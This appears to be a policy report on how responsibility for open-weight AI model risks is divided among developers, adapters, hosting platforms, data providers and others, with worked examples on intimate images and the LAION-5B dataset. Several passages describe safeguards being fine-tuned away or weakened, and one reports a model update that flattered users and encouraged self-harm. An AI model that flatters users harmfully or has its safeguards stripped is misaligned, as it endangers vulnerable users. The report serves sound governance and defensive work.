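# Dividing responsibility for the risks of open AI models across the supply chain

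## Open release and the actors in the supply chain

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets them by training the model on a very large number of examples. A company that keeps its weights private can decide who uses the model, watch what they do with it, and change or withdraw it. Publishing the weights hands much of that control to the sites that store the files, the people who modify the model, the firms that rent out computers to run it, and the businesses that build products on it. Dividing responsibility for open models means deciding what each of these actors should do to prevent harm, and which should answer for it when it happens.

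### Open weights, open source and closed models

In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described what people can do once they have a model's weights. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, remove some of the weights, or merge several models into one. These changes take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can also run the model on their own hardware without sending data to the developer, and give copies to anyone else.

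"Open source" properly means more than releasing a model's weights, though people often use the term for such models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks that users be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system, and argues that weights alone do not fully give them that freedom. Without the training code and a proper account of the data, outsiders cannot repeat the training or find out where a fault entered. Few prominent models meet this standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe the definition calls for. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classes EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo as fully open, classes Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi as open-weight, and puts Nvidia's Nemotron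 somewhere between because Nvidia publishes much of its data but not all. The difference matters for responsibility because a company that adapts an open-weight model can test how it behaves but usually cannot check what went into it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, places release options on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, a developer may let no outsider use the model, or offer it only through an app. It may also sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers, and may let customers fine-tune the model that way. The developer keeps the weights in all these cases, whereas open-weight and more open releases give users the model itself.

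The case for open release is strong for many models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so publication lets people study and adapt models they could not afford to build. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sharing their records with a third party. Researchers can examine the model directly, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Open models are also often cheap. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网,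 reported a web-design test in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words) against $50. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds two political benefits: more people get a say in what a model may do, and fewer products depend on the same few suppliers. It also notes that weights do not reveal the training data, and that developers of open models generally miss out on the user feedback that closed companies learn from.

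### Nine kinds of actor

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, offers a useful breakdown of the supply chain into nine kinds of actor. It came from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, after a workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub in April 2024.

| Actor | What it does | Example | What it controls |
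|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and cloud providers | Supply chips and rented computers | CoreWeave | Who gets computing power, and on what terms |
| Data providers | Supply datasets, whether or not they made them for AI | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | What the dataset contains |
| Model developers | Train models and release the weights | Meta, with Llama 3 | Choice of training data, built-in safeguards, the decision to release |
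| Hosting platforms | Store model files for others to find and download | Hugging Face | Which files stay up, and what uploaders must disclose |
| Model adapters | Fine-tune, compress or otherwise change a released model | The makers of Meditron, a medical version of Llama | How the changed model behaves |
| Application developers | Build models into products and services | Meta AI's web chatbot | Filters, user accounts, logs, complaint channels |
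| Distribution platforms | Carry applications and AI-made content to the public | Apple's App Store | What stays listed and how far content spreads |
| Users | Use the products, at work or privately | Medical patients | What they ask for and what they do with the answer |
| Evaluation providers | Test and audit models, or supply tools for managing them | METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models | What they test and what they report |

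Evaluation providers work alongside all the other actors, since someone may test a model at any stage. Srikumar and colleagues also list people outside the supply chain, including copyright holders whose work ends up in training data, people under surveillance by an AI system they never chose to use, and journalists and unions who can put pressure on the companies.

Models seldom pass from one actor to the next in the order the table lists them. An application developer may take a model straight from a hosting platform, with no adapter in between. Or one adapter may fine-tune the model, a second merge it with another model, and a third compress it for phones, each uploading the result to a hosting platform where the next actor can find it. Each round of fine-tuning may bring in a new data provider. By late 2026 people had built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen alone, according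 to 凤凰网's account of a Hugging Face survey, and Hugging Face held over three million public models.

By the end of July 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had each been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). A rule that covered only the popular models would therefore cover nearly all downloads but a smaller share of the danger, because one person with an obscure model can do a great deal of harm.

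Some companies also fill several roles in the supply chain at once. Meta trains Llama, runs a chatbot on it and owns Facebook, where AI-made images circulate. Nvidia and AMD make chips, but they also published more new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026 than any other company, over 200 each. Nvidia counts as a model developer because it trained large models of its own. AMD is mainly an adapter, since it uploaded many converted versions of other people's very large models but no original model of that size. 华尔街见闻 also noted that most American open models above 100 billion parameters (weights) in those months were adaptations of Chinese ones. A single model may therefore pass through two legal systems before it reaches any customer.

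Conversely, several organisations can share one role. The "data provider", for example, can be thousands of websites. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, identify four roles in the supply of data: creators, who make or label it; hosts, who store it; aggregators, who decide what belongs in a collection; and users, who train on it. An aggregator may store none of the data it lists, and a host may not know that its files are in a dataset.

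It is safer to assign duties by activity than by type of company, because companies of the same type can have very different powers. Srikumar and colleagues note that a hosting platform that lets visitors run a model on its own servers can monitor use much as an application developer can, while a platform that only stores files cannot.

### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosting platforms to remove the original, but it could not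 have updated or deleted the copies already on other people's machines.

Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main platforms is still a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. Determined people can find another copy, and developers sometimes choose channels that nobody can shut down, as when the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. Sheh and Geappen describe how batch numbers let a food manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient to its supplier, who then warns every other customer to recall their products. Record-keeping for AI models is much less developed. Even with perfect records, an open-weight developer would know whom to warn, but each recipient would still have to choose to delete the file.

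The developer also loses sight of how people use the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where it may run. On a private computer, nobody else observes its use. On general-purpose servers rented from a cloud company, the developer sees nothing by default. On a service that specialises in running models, the operator knows which model each customer has chosen and could agree with the developer to watch for abuse. NTIA expects large and heavily used models to run mostly in commercial data centres, where take-down requests have more force. This is some reassurance about the most capable models but very little about the rest, and models with under one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face among those whose size is known.

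The operator of a closed model can correct it for every customer at once, but an open-weight developer can only publish an update and hope that people install it. Products built on the earlier version keep its flaws until their makers install the update, and a developer who adapts the model two steps down the chain may never hear that an update exists.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. Some are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and whoever runs the model can choose not to use them. Others are trained into the model, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think current protective techniques can at best make such tampering laborious. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, and customers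 who can fine-tune these models through an API have weakened their safeguards, but the company can see this happening, block the account and patch the model.

With a closed model, one company typically trains, hosts, monitors, repairs and sells the model, so an injured person or a regulator knows where to start. Srikumar and colleagues accept that this may simplify accountability, but note that it also gives outsiders less visibility and concentrates power. With an open model, the same tasks fall to different organisations that may have no contract with each other and may not know the others exist. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these organisations can introduce harmful behaviour, and that having so many involved makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

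### Marginal risk

Loss of control matters to the extent that a model lets people do harm that existing models and other technologies do not already make possible. This added risk is usually called marginal risk. NTIA breaks it into three comparisons: with closed models of the same class, with less capable AI and ordinary technology such as search engines, and with open models already in circulation, which no rule can now withdraw.

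The idea has wide support because it keeps regulators from restricting open models for dangers that a library or a closed chatbot presents equally, but it has been hard to apply. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly measured how much open models added to the risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this kind.

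How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same benchmark score 64 days earlier. On capability alone, Kimi added little that customers could not already buy. But the equal scores are weak evidence of equal risk, because an attacker using Kimi does not have to get past the filters and monitoring that the closed model's developer has in place.

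Judging each release only by the risk it adds to existing models can also hide a gradual rise in risk, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens to the slowly heating water around a frog. If each of ten releases raises risk by only 5% over the one before, each step looks tolerable, but the total rises by 63%. Better defences across society can offset some of this increase. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe model does not justify releasing another, and that evidence for restricting a model may emerge only after its release. A model that looked safe at release can also cause more harm later as people fine-tune it.

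The 2025 report proposes that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, and then measure each release against that fixed level as well as against its predecessor. When Srikumar and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had said what level of risk should stop an open release.

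## Matching each safeguard to the actors who can carry it out

After a government or company decides how much risk to accept from an open-weight model, someone has to carry out the measures that keep the risk at that level. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that an intervention tends to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For an open model, several actors may be candidates, and each may lack something needed to prevent the harm.

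### Four tests for who should act

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution to a risk, knowledge of it, control over it, and capacity to prevent harm. Control and capacity overlap, but an actor can have the power to change a model without the money or skill to change it well. The paper is mainly about businesses such as banks and online platforms, which must answer to UK regulators for what their AI systems do. It proposes keeping those businesses primarily responsible, but also holding suppliers to account for the risks those suppliers helped create.

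The four tests can point to different actors. Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that a software firm built on a medical model. Two volunteers made the medical model by fine-tuning a large company's open-weight model, and the fine-tuning left their version overconfident about drug doses. The volunteers contributed most to the fault. The large company knows most about how the original model fails and has the staff to investigate, but it has never heard of the clinic. The clinic knows that its patients ask about doses, but not that the model handles those questions badly. The software firm can add a filter or switch off the chatbot immediately, but it may have no one who can tell which answers are wrong.

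Reed and colleagues follow the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor in arguing that accountability makes sense only where the same body has both knowledge and control. AI supply chains tend to separate the two. Developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically able, yet they fit the models to the settings where harm occurs. Businesses at the end of the chain understand the setting but may not know about faults that arose earlier. Some suppliers keep what they know confidential, and others do not realise that they have created a risk. A fault may also appear only when two suppliers' components work together, in which case neither supplier would have known of a fault to report.

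Information can move along the supply chain more easily than control. For example, a developer can warn people about a fault in copies of its model that it no longer controls. When assigning a safeguard, it therefore makes sense to start with the actor who controls the relevant step, check that it has the money and skill to act, and then require others to give it the information it lacks. Who contributed to a harm matters more for deciding who should pay for it, since the actor that caused a problem may no longer be able to fix it.

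In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for British policymakers, Brown (2023) points out that a company using an AI system needs to know how its suppliers built it and needs a way to report problems to whichever supplier can best fix them. Brown warns that some small businesses selling directly to customers will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk themselves.

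Contracts can require the parties to share some of this information. The UK's financial regulator expects a bank that outsources a service to ensure that the supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator, and opens its data and premises to auditors. According to Reed and colleagues, these rules encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. But a bank pays its supplier and can switch to another. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually pays nothing and accepts a standard licence, so a regulator that wants developers to share information with adapters will probably have to require it directly.

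The knowledge test can also discourage monitoring. If a law penalises only those who knew about a danger, a company can plead ignorance by not looking, whereas careful monitoring produces evidence against it. Reed and colleagues expect companies to prefer ignorance when knowledge would arrive too late to prevent harm but early enough to make them liable. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, sees a similar problem among technical experts, who could foresee harmful AI behaviour given time and resources but currently have the least incentive to do so. A better test would be based on what an actor could have found out with reasonable effort.

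### Partnership on AI's fifteen safeguards

On April 11, 2024, Partnership on AI held a workshop with GitHub where experts from industry, universities and civil society discussed who should do what about the most advanced open models. Srikumar and colleagues then set out fifteen safeguards, many of them from Partnership on AI's earlier guidance for developers, and grouped them by whether they prevent harm, detect it or respond to it. They named one or more primary actors for each safeguard and, for some, secondary actors who should consider, adapt or support it.

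| Stage | Safeguard | Primary actors | Secondary actors | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source training data responsibly and filter it | Model developers | Model adapters | Cleaning a very large dataset takes money and expertise, and some harmful material gets through |
| Prevent | Test for safety and misuse, in-house and with outsiders | Model developers | Model adapters, application developers | Testers cannot anticipate every misuse |
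| Prevent | Mark AI-generated content | Model developers, application developers | None | People can run an open text model without the watermarking step |
| Prevent | Provide guidance and safety tools for those who build on the model | Model developers | Model adapters | Developers cannot make anyone follow the guidance |
| Prevent | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Model developers | None | Usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce the licence |
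| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting platforms | None | Reviews before upload are hard to fit with frequent new versions |
| Prevent | Add safety measures for a particular use | Model adapters, application developers | None | Small organisations may not be able to afford them |
| Prevent | Release the model in stages | Model developers | None | The weights may leak during a restricted stage |
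| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Model developers | Model adapters | Others can modify the model to remove them |
| Prevent | Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" to the model | Model developers | None | Determined misusers may remove or disguise them |
| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended use and user feedback | Model developers, application developers | Model adapters, hosting platforms | Developers see little of how people use downloaded copies |
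| Detect | Open channels for reporting incidents | Model developers, hosting platforms, application developers | Model adapters | People have to know about the channels and trust them |
| Respond | Enforce consequences for breaking the rules | Hosting platforms, application developers | None | User accounts make it easier to act against uploaders than downloaders |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing models | Model developers, hosting platforms | Model adapters | Developers cannot shut down systems that others have built on the weights |
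| Respond | Publish transparency reports to a common standard | Model developers, hosting platforms, application developers | None | Nobody can collect full usage data from private computers |

Model developers are primary actors for twelve of the fifteen safeguards, application developers for six and hosting platforms for five. Ten of the safeguards aim to prevent harm. Prevention suits open models because nobody can recall them after release, but it leaves developers with most of the work beforehand.

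Adapters are the primary actors for only one safeguard and secondary actors for seven. One seems too few, because an adapter who fine-tunes a model on new data may be the only person able to filter that data or test the result. In 2024 Srikumar and colleagues described adaptation as a young part of the supply chain that might deserve closer attention as it matured. Adaptation has since become so common that it would make more sense to treat the adapter as the primary actor for anything the adaptation changes.

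The summary table in the original report has columns for only four kinds of actor: developers, adapters, hosting platforms and application developers. The report's map of the supply chain also includes cloud companies, data providers, distribution platforms and evaluation providers, but the table assigns them none of the fifteen safeguards. The developer must clean the training data, while the organisation that compiled the dataset has no duty to clean it first. The developer should also invite outside testers, who have no duties of their own. Srikumar and colleagues call the table an "initial workshop consensus" and leave open which actors are best suited to which measures, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a final division of responsibility.

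### NIST's draft guideline

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, covered more of the supply chain in its draft guideline AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The guideline deals with deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models, from developing weapons to creating intimate images of real people. NIST wrote it mainly for the original developers, who know the most about a model's design, can reduce risks early, and decide how the model first reaches other people. But in the third section, NIST suggests what eight other groups can do.

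NIST asks compute providers to protect model weights and other sensitive material from theft. Hosting platforms should adopt terms of service that discourage misuse, and should watch for violations and report them. NIST gives the same advice to adapters, application developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems, which is to start from the original developer's risk information and then deal with the risks of their own product and setting. It gives app stores and other distribution platforms much the same tasks as hosting platforms, and also asks them to add safeguards to any model that people can run directly on their service. Outside evaluators can check developers' work, help set standards for audits, and find ways to bring evidence of real-world harm into risk assessments.

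The other three groups are partly or wholly outside the supply chain. Academic researchers can develop new safeguards and better ways to measure risk. Government agencies can study the most sensitive dangers in secret, enforce the law and help society withstand misuse. Users and the public can report incidents and flaws.

NIST's list therefore gives duties to three of the four actors that Srikumar and colleagues left without any. The fourth, the data provider, has no entry. Datasets come up only in the entry on hosting platforms, because these platforms distribute datasets as well as models. The entry on compute providers is also of limited use for open models. Protecting weights from theft matters only until the developer publishes them, and NIST does not ask cloud companies to look out for customers who run a model to cause harm.

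The draft appears to have stalled. NIST invited comments until March 15, 2025, but President Trump had already rescinded Executive Order 14110, one of the draft's legal foundations, in January (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). In December 2025 the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the draft as "processing consultation". NIST has published later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but apparently no final version of AI 800-1. The draft may have had some indirect influence, since the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to use it in preparing security controls for AI systems.

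More recent American guidance is narrower. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.) In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the need to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as one area for future work.

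### Separating those who build from those who judge

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, divide the actors into just three groups. Builders and enablers include developers, investors, research funders and open-source communities. Evaluators and standard-setters include government safety institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity. Implementers and enforcers are mostly governments and other public institutions. This separates the people who make a model from those who decide whether it is safe enough and those who enforce the decision. It also includes funders, who can set conditions before a model exists.

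The groups are too broad for assigning particular safeguards. An investor and a developer are both builders and enablers, but an investor cannot filter a chatbot's answers. The recommendations are more specific. Safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, with experts in fields such as chemical weapons helping to work out how models could be misused. Developers would prepare restricted release for the most dangerous models, and funders would support research on safeguards that are hard to remove.

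*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends starting with a particular harm instead of the actors, mapping everything that produces it, including the organisations and laws involved, and then choosing where to intervene. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm. The essay warns that companies could likewise make each model less dangerous without much reducing the harm people suffer.

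The essay borrows four criteria from the regulatory scholars Abbott and Snidal for deciding who should carry out each task: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. Expertise and operational capacity overlap with the tests that Reed and colleagues propose, but independence and representativeness do not. Under these two criteria, a developer may be the wrong judge of its own model even if it is the most capable one, because it has a financial interest in the result and does not represent the people the model could hurt.

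Some scholars think that companies must manage the risks themselves, since governments have far less expertise and money. The Knight Institute essay accepts that companies' knowledge is necessary but proposes splitting the work. Its main example is the fight against child sexual abuse images. Independent experts at a US nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, judge which images are illegal and share their hashes, short codes that let a computer recognise copies of a file. Technology companies then use the hashes to remove copies on a large scale. Extending this approach to the auditing of advanced AI models would be expensive. Researchers cited in the essay estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US could need hundreds of staff.

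### A worked example: intimate images

Non-consensual intimate images are a useful test of any way of dividing responsibility, because many actors can do something about them but none can stop them alone. Some are real photographs that people share without permission, and others are fakes that show a real person naked. Suppose a man wants to make a fake nude picture of a colleague from photographs on her social media page.

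The first chance to prevent someone from using a model to make a fake nude image of a colleague comes when the model's training images are compiled. The compiler can remove intimate pictures that were never meant to be public, but needs help to recognise them. StopNCII.org and Take It Down, two nonprofit services that work with victims, have databases that companies can use to find such images. The Knight Institute essay argues that dataset compilers are better placed than model developers to do this filtering, because they choose what goes into the dataset and can clean it once for every model, whereas otherwise each developer has to clean its own copy. Even thorough filtering does not solve the whole problem, since a model can learn to draw naked bodies from lawful pictures and then add the colleague's face.

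A developer can go further by removing all nude images from the training data. In 2024 leading developers promised the White House to do this for certain models and to test repeatedly for abusive output. Developers need victims' organisations to help define what counts as abuse, and outside auditors to check the results. The testing has an ethical limit because, as NIST notes, a fully realistic test could involve making an intimate image of a real person. If the developer does nothing, the man can use the model as released, and every application developer has to supply its own protection. Effective safeguards may lead him to look for an adapted version instead.

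Someone fine-tuning the model for portraits may have weakened its safeguards by accident. A duty to retest the model would help in that case, provided the developer has explained what the safeguards should block. But an adapter who trains a model specifically to undress people will ignore any such duty. Srikumar and colleagues recommend distinguishing recklessness from deliberate misuse, and the distinction matters here because the hosting platform has to act against a malicious adapter, by removing the model or making it harder to find. To do this, the platform needs complaints from the public and accurate descriptions of what models do. Unless it acts, the man can find the model with a simple search, and even after removal he can still use any copy that someone has already downloaded.

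A man who wants to make a nude image of someone without consent may prefer an app to running a model himself. Unlike the dataset compiler and the model developer, the app's developer can see the photograph he uploads and the request he types. The app's developer can therefore refuse the request, check the output for nudity and give victims a way to complain. This takes less work if the model developer has supplied a good filter. If the app's developer does nothing, the man can make the image without any technical skill.

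Sometimes the app exists to make such pictures. A 2023 report by the research firm Graphika, which Srikumar and colleagues cite, described AI "undressing" as a large-scale online business. Appealing to the owner of such an app is useless, so the job of stopping it falls to the companies the business depends on, such as app stores, cloud providers and payment firms. In 2024 payment companies promised to help detect and limit payments to businesses that produce or publish these images. Neither Partnership on AI's nine kinds of actor nor NIST's groups include payment companies, although cutting off an app company's income may work when the company ignores everyone else.

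Once the man posts the picture, the social network can remove it and look for copies. Detection software misses some fakes, and the Knight Institute essay argues that victims should ultimately set the standard for removal. The network therefore needs the colleague to report the picture. US law now requires platforms to remove such images when a victim reports them. If the network does nothing, the picture can spread even if everyone earlier in the chain acted responsibly.

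Some rules cover the spread of images but not their creation. Reed and colleagues describe an investigation of the social network X by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom could examine whether X had protected its users from encountering illegal AI-made images, but had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them. The hardest case is a man who runs an adapted model on his own computer to make a picture of a female colleague, then shows it to a few friends. No company sees him make it, and if the colleague finds out, she may have to rely on laws that apply to the man himself.

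### Signs of a bad allocation

Some allocations give an actor a duty without the means to perform it. Srikumar and colleagues make developers jointly responsible for monitoring misuse, while accepting that they may see little of it after an open release. A developer can read public forums and respond to complaints, so a rule should require those things instead of monitoring in general. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The same problem can arise at the other end of the chain, when a regulator holds a business liable for a fault that its suppliers never disclosed.

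A duty can also go undone because too many actors share it. Partnership on AI's scheme lists developers, hosting platforms and application developers as primary actors for incident reporting. If the colleague complains to all of them, each may expect another to deal with it. Giving each actor a separate task would prevent this. The application developer could record the incident and block the user, the hosting platform could decide by a fixed deadline whether to remove the model, and the model developer could warn the adapters it knows about.

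Controls that nobody has been asked to use are easy to miss because they don't appear in any list of duties. One way to find them is to check what harm each actor could prevent, including actors usually left out of the supply chain, and whether anyone has asked it to do so. Neither Partnership on AI nor NIST asks dataset compilers to clean their collections, or cloud companies to act against customers who run abusive applications. There may be good reasons to leave a control unused. For example, a cloud company might have to inspect its customers' private work, and a legislator could reasonably decide that the loss of privacy would be worse than the harm prevented.

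## Setting duties for data providers and model developers

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next word or word fragment across trillions of examples. Shorter training afterwards teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. If the pretraining data never contained that knowledge, someone adapting the model has to find suitable material and train the model on it. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that removing a capability is extremely hard once a model has it. This difficulty is the main reason to place duties on whoever chooses the training data.

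### Who controls what in the training data

A dataset publisher can screen a collection before anyone trains a model on it. The publisher can compare images against lists of known illegal ones, record where each item came from, restrict who may download the collection, and correct or withdraw it when someone finds a fault. But the publisher does not know which other datasets a developer will add, and cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

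The developer decides which datasets to combine, and some dangers arise only from the combination. According to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, an image model can become able to produce abuse images either by training on real ones or by combining what it has learned from adult pornography with what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children. A dataset publisher can remove the illegal images, but if the pornography and the pictures of children come from two lawful datasets, only the developer can keep them apart. The developer can also filter the data by topic, test whether the filter worked, and tell actors later in the supply chain what it did.

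Data providers and model developers both need to keep records of where their data came from. Amazon told US Senator Chuck Grassley that in 2025 it had found 1,098,047 instances of possible child abuse material in public web data, removed them before training its models, and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) quoted child safety officials who complained that Amazon had not said where the material came from, which could prevent police from finding the perpetrators and protecting the victims. Amazon replied in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned the centre in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them. Screening kept the material out of Amazon's models but did little to help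 the victims, whereas a record of each file's web address would have given investigators an initial lead.

### The LAION-5B dataset

LAION is a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for AI research. It compiled LAION-5B from Common Crawl's archive as an index of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. The index contained no pictures, so anyone training a model on it had to download the pictures from the links.

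In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, matched hashes of the pictures against lists of known abuse images, then used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find cases not on the lists. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, this turned up 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. These are a tiny fraction of the 5.8 billion total, and Thiel was cautious about their effect because a model can produce such images without training on any. But Thiel thought they probably had some influence, and was concerned that repeated copies of a picture would reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

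By then developers had been using LAION's data for more than a year. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator trained on it, came out in October 2022. The journalists O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Google had also built its Imagen model on a LAION dataset, but decided in 2022 not to release it after an audit of the data found pornography and racist slurs. Google's decision shows that a developer can catch problems a data publisher has missed if it checks the data before releasing the weights. Many other image generators derive from LAION's data, though it is not always clear which.

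LAION (2024) withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada then supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses. LAION had already hashed the images in its index to guard against tampering, so it could find matches without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably dead by then. On August 30, 2024, it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, to people who state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

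People with an old copy can compare it with the new index and delete whatever LAION has dropped. They can't tell from this which links were illegal, because LAION also dropped tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones whose captions and automatic safety scores looked suspicious. This method is a good model for correcting a dataset after release, although it depends on people choosing to use it. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse material. That limit covers only images the two organisations already knew about, since a new image has no hash on their lists.

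LAION also complained that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before publication, although the Stanford team had known about the problem for weeks or months. If publishers have a duty to withdraw faulty data, it is reasonable to expect researchers to report faults to them promptly.

Correcting the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until August 29, 2024, when Runway, which had released it, took it down. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of old research models, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thorn found that other hosting platforms, including GitHub and Civitai, appeared to have taken no similar action. It also found what seemed to be a copy of the original dataset on Hugging Face, which disabled access after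 Thorn reported it.

No one was clearly responsible for any of this. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, said LAION was responsible for filtering the data it took. LAION said it had built rigorous filters. It later accepted "full accountability" for the accuracy of its publications, but said a small nonprofit cannot clean up the whole web. Stability AI had helped fund the dataset and supplied computing power for the model, but said it had not released that version. Runway had released it, building on work by researchers at a university in Munich. Hugging Face had also helped fund the dataset, and it hosted the model. According to Thorn, no law at the time made anyone liable for ignoring guidelines on cleaning training data.

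Control over the data suggests a clearer division. LAION chose what went into the index and was best placed to screen the links. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that abuse images might get in, and Thiel's report suggested that they might have filtered better if they had consulted child-safety experts earlier. The organisations that trained Stable Diffusion were best placed to screen the pictures they downloaded, and Runway could have withheld the model. Thorn doubts that even careful work by all of them would have had much effect on its own, because offenders mostly use versions that hobbyists have trained further on pornography.

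### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The law defines which images of children are illegal, but deciding what scientific knowledge to leave out of a model is harder, because a paper on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering such material works at all. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats.

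Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. For most of the training data, however, the researchers skipped it and discarded every document the word list had caught. These made up over 8% of documents, and many were harmless.

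The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. On threat-related biology questions, they did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers like those the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, so someone adapting a model for an innocent purpose is unlikely to undo the filter.

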